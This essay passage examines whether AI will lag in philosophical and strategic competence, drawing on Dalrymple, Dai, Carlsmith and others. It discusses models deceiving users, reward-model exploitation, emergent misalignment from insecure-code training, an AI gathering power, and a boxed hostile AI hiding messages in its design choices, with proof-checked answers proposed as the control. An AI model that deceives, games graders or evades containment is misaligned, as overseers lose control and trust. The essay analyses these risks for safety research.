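David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a £59 million British government research programme on AI safety, thinks models are already acquiring the missing wisdom. By wisdom he means the ability to perceive what is truly good, which he believes is objective. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had been testing each new language model for wisdom since GPT-2. He saw little until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to be moving in the right direction. Later models have mostly continued the trend, though he called Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps backwards. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022.

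Dalrymple bases his explanation on a finding that also worries safety researchers, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training on one kind of bad behaviour brings out others, and training on good behaviour should work the same way. He thinks human writing is slightly more good than evil on average, so pretraining gives models a good start. In his view, training with a wise judge then makes them better, while training them merely to pass tests makes them more deceptive.

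If he is right, the lag in premise 5 is partly a side effect of training on checked answers, and developers can reduce it by doing less of that training. He expects them to, because people won't buy a deceptive product. But customers can only reject deception they notice, and that training also produces the skills they pay for.

His evidence is hard to assess. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it comes from experience he can't pass on to others, and invited listeners to question the models for themselves. But a model that had only learned to sound wise would also do well in such a conversation.

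*Dialogue* (January 2026), a written debate between Dalrymple and the AI safety researcher Gabriel Alfour, shows the difficulty. Alfour said that models contradict themselves on moral questions depending on how people ask, and that they regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive users. He said they understood what goodness is but did not reliably act on it, just as a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam. He thought existing benchmarks measured this understanding badly, but that someone with over 1,000 hours of experience could judge a new model in about two hours.

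Dalrymple also said that he had regained his confidence in an objective good partly by talking to language models about it, and admitted that this would make some people suspicious. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if AI is more persuasive than it is wise, a thoughtful person who spent hundreds of hours with it could come away with the same conviction. We would expect the same report whether the models gave him good reasons or merely persuaded him, so it should change our estimates very little.

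His second line of defence is to have many systems work together. If each of 20 systems has a one in a thousand chance of turning on its users on any given day, he told The Cognitive Revolution, a majority will never do so together. This is true if their failures are independent. But if all 20 share a flaw that the same event triggers, they could all turn on their users on the same day, about once every three years on average. He therefore wants the systems to differ in their instructions, and preferably in their weights.

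Even if Dalrymple is too optimistic, AI that lags in philosophy may still be no worse at it than the people it advises. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI will probably come closer than people do to the right answers on important moral questions, even if it never finds them. Bentham's Bulldog expects future models at least to make level-headed decisions and consider such questions carefully. If so, relying on AI despite the lag would be less dangerous than leaving hard choices to politicians, unless people questioned AI's mistakes less than they question politicians' mistakes.

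### Is the programme too broad?

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on AI's philosophical competence. Of four people he knew, one expected AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, so that the copies could do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but was too busy to write it up. The other two thought the problem mattered but worked on something else. Dai admitted that he wasn't making much progress on his own.

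A commenter who was building a company gave several reasons for not working on metaphilosophy. The commenter called it "hopelessly broad", because anybody who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it. The commenter also argued that people reason badly over long chains of abstract steps unless they keep testing themselves against reality, and so expected to learn more philosophy from running a company than from thinking alone. The last two reasons were that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, and that preventing extinction in the next few years was more urgent.

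This applies the argument from checkable feedback to people. It is a fair warning about how Dai's programme might fail, but it doesn't show that the problem is unimportant. Dai asked for examples of people who had cleared up philosophical questions by building things. The commenter replied that acting in the world had taught them more about their own values than reading could have, but this is a personal report that is hard for anyone else to check.

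Another commenter argued that the possibility that there is no correct way to do philosophy makes the problem more urgent. If no fact settles how philosophical questions should be handled, people have to choose for themselves, and they need to do so before they start handing decisions over to machines.

Other critics want Dai to narrow the problem. One worried that somebody could use the lack of a solution to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause in AI development, without showing why the problem matters so much. The critic thought bargaining between people with different values could secure perhaps 80% to 90% of what the future could offer without settling philosophy. The figure is a guess, but it suggests that researchers could make the task more manageable by listing the philosophical mistakes that bargaining can't repair and starting with those. Carlsmith's example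 of manipulation would be near the top of the list, since a bargain means little if one side has manipulated the other.

### Differential intellectual progress

Most proposed responses aim to change the order in which knowledge arrives. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence could destroy everything people value if it is uncontrolled, but could bring enormous benefits if it is controlled. They recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". According to *Differential intellectual progress*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, they treated differential technological development as a special case. Differential technological development concerns the order in which technologies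 arrive, such as developing a vaccine before anybody can engineer the virus.

The same page gives a reason why the order matters for AI. People can build a dangerous system if they know how to make it powerful, but to build a safe and powerful one they also need to know how to make it safe. So progress on power alone brings the dangerous system closer.

If the argument from checkable feedback is right, training on checked answers speeds up engineering more than philosophy, which is the wrong direction for reducing risk. People can respond by slowing engineering, speeding up philosophy, or arranging to need less philosophy. But they can't always tell which progress reduces risk. For example, a better proof assistant helps engineers verify that a power station's software is safe, but it also gives developers a better checker for training stronger models.

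### Pausing development

Dai would prefer to pause AI development now. William MacAskill shares his worry that the future could go badly even if humanity survives, and has estimated that such a future would on average achieve only 5% to 10% of its potential value. But Dai understands him to favour a pause later, once AI has reached human level. One participant in their discussion thought a pause might be ten times more useful then, because AI could help with the problems.

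Dai's reply rests on premises 1 to 4. If AI learns checkable skills first, then during a later pause it will speed up mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy, where the help would be needed. If AI becomes good at philosophy as a by-product of general ability, waiting to pause makes more sense.

A pause would delay new medicines and other benefits, and it would be hard to arrange. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a general slowdown was no longer realistic, mainly because China has a serious programme to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment. He thought only a dramatic warning might change that. He thought the United States and China could still agree to give only vetted organisations access to the most capable models.

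If the public will tolerate only one short pause, an early one could also use up that tolerance before AI is dangerous or useful enough to justify pausing. Dai answers that the first pause could make the next one easier by setting a precedent and leaving the necessary institutions in place. He suggests ending the pause once people know how to build aligned AI that is competent at philosophy and strategy, but if nobody can check that competence, governments would argue indefinitely about whether the condition had been met.

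### Training and testing for philosophy

Developers could deliberately teach AI philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building tests of philosophical ability and training models not to give sloppy answers. Carlsmith wants developers to collect examples of skilled people applying principles to new situations while facing them, instead of relying on academic papers. He would also train models in related skills, such as legal analysis, forecasting and close reading of literature. He would let models reflect on their own ethical principles, and perhaps revise them, in a contained setting where researchers can see what happens.

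All of this, like the escalating ladder and Shulman's proposal, assumes that the graders described as weaker in premise 4 can still teach a model enough. Hiring philosophers to grade essays wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. If 200 philosophers each marked one essay an hour for 30 hours a week, they would mark 240,000 essays in 40 weeks, at a cost of $24 million if they were paid $100 an hour. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero received about 22 times as many grades in training, so developers would have to use the philosophers' marks to train a reward model that supplies the remaining grades, and the system being trained could learn to exploit that model.

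Dalrymple recommends training a model on its own wise grading of its work instead of on checked answers. This avoids the cost of experts but works only if the model is already a good judge. The experiment in which a model rewarded itself for agreeing with its own majority answer shows how badly self-grading can go wrong.

Training a model on graded philosophy essays also risks teaching it the graders' own tastes. One reader of Dai's 2024 post pointed out that philosophers disagree about what good philosophy is. Analytic philosophers, who prize clear definitions and explicit arguments, often dismiss work by followers of Jacques Derrida as obscure, and those followers may dismiss analytic work as shallow. If the model became famous for its philosophy, people might mistake one school's habits for wisdom, which is the kind of false confidence Dai fears.

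### Improving people's judgement

Developers could use AI to help people think better instead of trying to make AI itself wise. It could find the weakest premise in a minister's plan, forecast the plan's results, or show a committee where its members disagree. These tools depend on premise 2 being only partly true, because they use the parts of philosophy and strategy that people can check. People would still make the remaining judgements.

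That judgement takes time. Dai describes philosophical debate as an exponentially growing tree of arguments and replies. If each argument or reply draws three serious replies and the debate goes ten levels deep, there are nearly 90,000 replies, and spending five minutes on each would take more than three working years. AI could choose which branches are worth reading, but that choice also takes philosophical judgement, and busy people will be tempted to ask the AI for the answer.

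Dai now thinks that strategic competence may matter even more than philosophical competence. By strategic competence he means deciding what to aim for and which problems to work on, since he expects companies to train AI to carry out concrete tasks anyway. Someone with a billion dollars to spend on safety could ask a good strategist what else to spend it on, or what question they had failed to ask. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists dangers he has struggled to make leaders understand, and he considers the hope that AI advisers will recognise them. But an adviser that lags in philosophy and strategy may miss the same dangers as the leaders.

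Strategic skill also helps people with bad aims. An adviser that can help a health minister win support for vaccines can also help a dictator divide the opposition. Dai thinks this danger is greater for strategy than for philosophy. One commenter thought developers could reduce it by deliberately building tools that make individuals and groups better at strategy. That might help if members of a group have to explain their aims to each other, but a ruling party could use the tools too. Advisers may also give different people different answers, and Dai has wondered what Elon Musk hears about philosophy from Grok, his own AI model.

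### Postponing irreversible choices

If the lag is temporary, people can wait for AI to get better at philosophy before they do anything permanent. They could use AI to design better batteries now and decide later who owns other planets. This weakens premise 5 somewhat, since a mistake that people can reverse does less harm.

This approach does not work for some decisions. If one country waits to settle rules for space while another launches spacecraft, the second will set the rules. Waiting can also prolong a wrong that is not yet widely recognised, as it did when governments put off abolishing slavery. And people can make a permanent choice gradually without ever deciding to. After ten years of taking an AI's advice every day, an official may no longer be able to do the job without it.

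Leaving a choice open also gains nothing if the people who eventually make it are no wiser. The same doubt applies to handing decisions to AI. In a podcast episode with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, Forethought discussed whether people should be able to take control back or should bind themselves to the arrangement. If people can take control back, they can correct an AI that reasons badly, but they can also overrule one that reasons well and reaches conclusions they dislike. As long as AI's philosophy is hard to check, keeping the power to reverse is safer, because people who had bound themselves could not correct a mistake they discovered later.

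Keeping options open can be a reason to gather power. Dai thinks a wise person who is unsure about ethics should avoid doing anything terrible, collect generally useful resources now, and decide later how to use them. He expects a wise AI to conclude the same about itself, and people would find it hard to tell such an AI from one that simply wanted control.

### Checkable safety work first

The remaining response makes use of premises 1 and 2. If AI is best at checkable work, people can start with the safety work they can check. Carlsmith's plan for alignment research follows this order, and he would take the same approach to the hardest philosophical questions.

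Dalrymple described a stricter version to The Cognitive Revolution. People keep a powerful AI in a sealed computer and give it only problems with a single best answer. For example, they might ask for a face mask design with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice between them. So the specification adds perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design is best. The AI also has to prove that its design is the best one, and a program checks the proof. This leaves the AI able to refuse to answer, but not to choose a harmful answer.

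Dalrymple estimates that such problems account for 5% to 12% of the economy, so a society that used AI only in this way would give up most of the possible benefits. People would also have to audit a formal model of the relevant science, because a proof guarantees nothing if its assumptions are false. In 2022 he expected the necessary tools to be ready in five to ten years. He now thinks they will arrive too late to prevent dangerous AI, and would use them to help trustworthy systems defend against rogue ones.

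If Dai is right about legible problems, success with checkable safety work could bring a release forward while the uncheckable problems remain. A company might show regulators 200 passed safety tests and a proof that its software has no known type of flaw, and win approval for a system even though nobody has examined its judgement about people. To avoid this, a regulator could require companies to report the questions they couldn't test, and to limit what a system may do until somebody has studied those questions. These limits would matter most for manipulation, because an AI that discusses its findings with researchers all day has many more chances to influence people than one that sends its proofs to another program.
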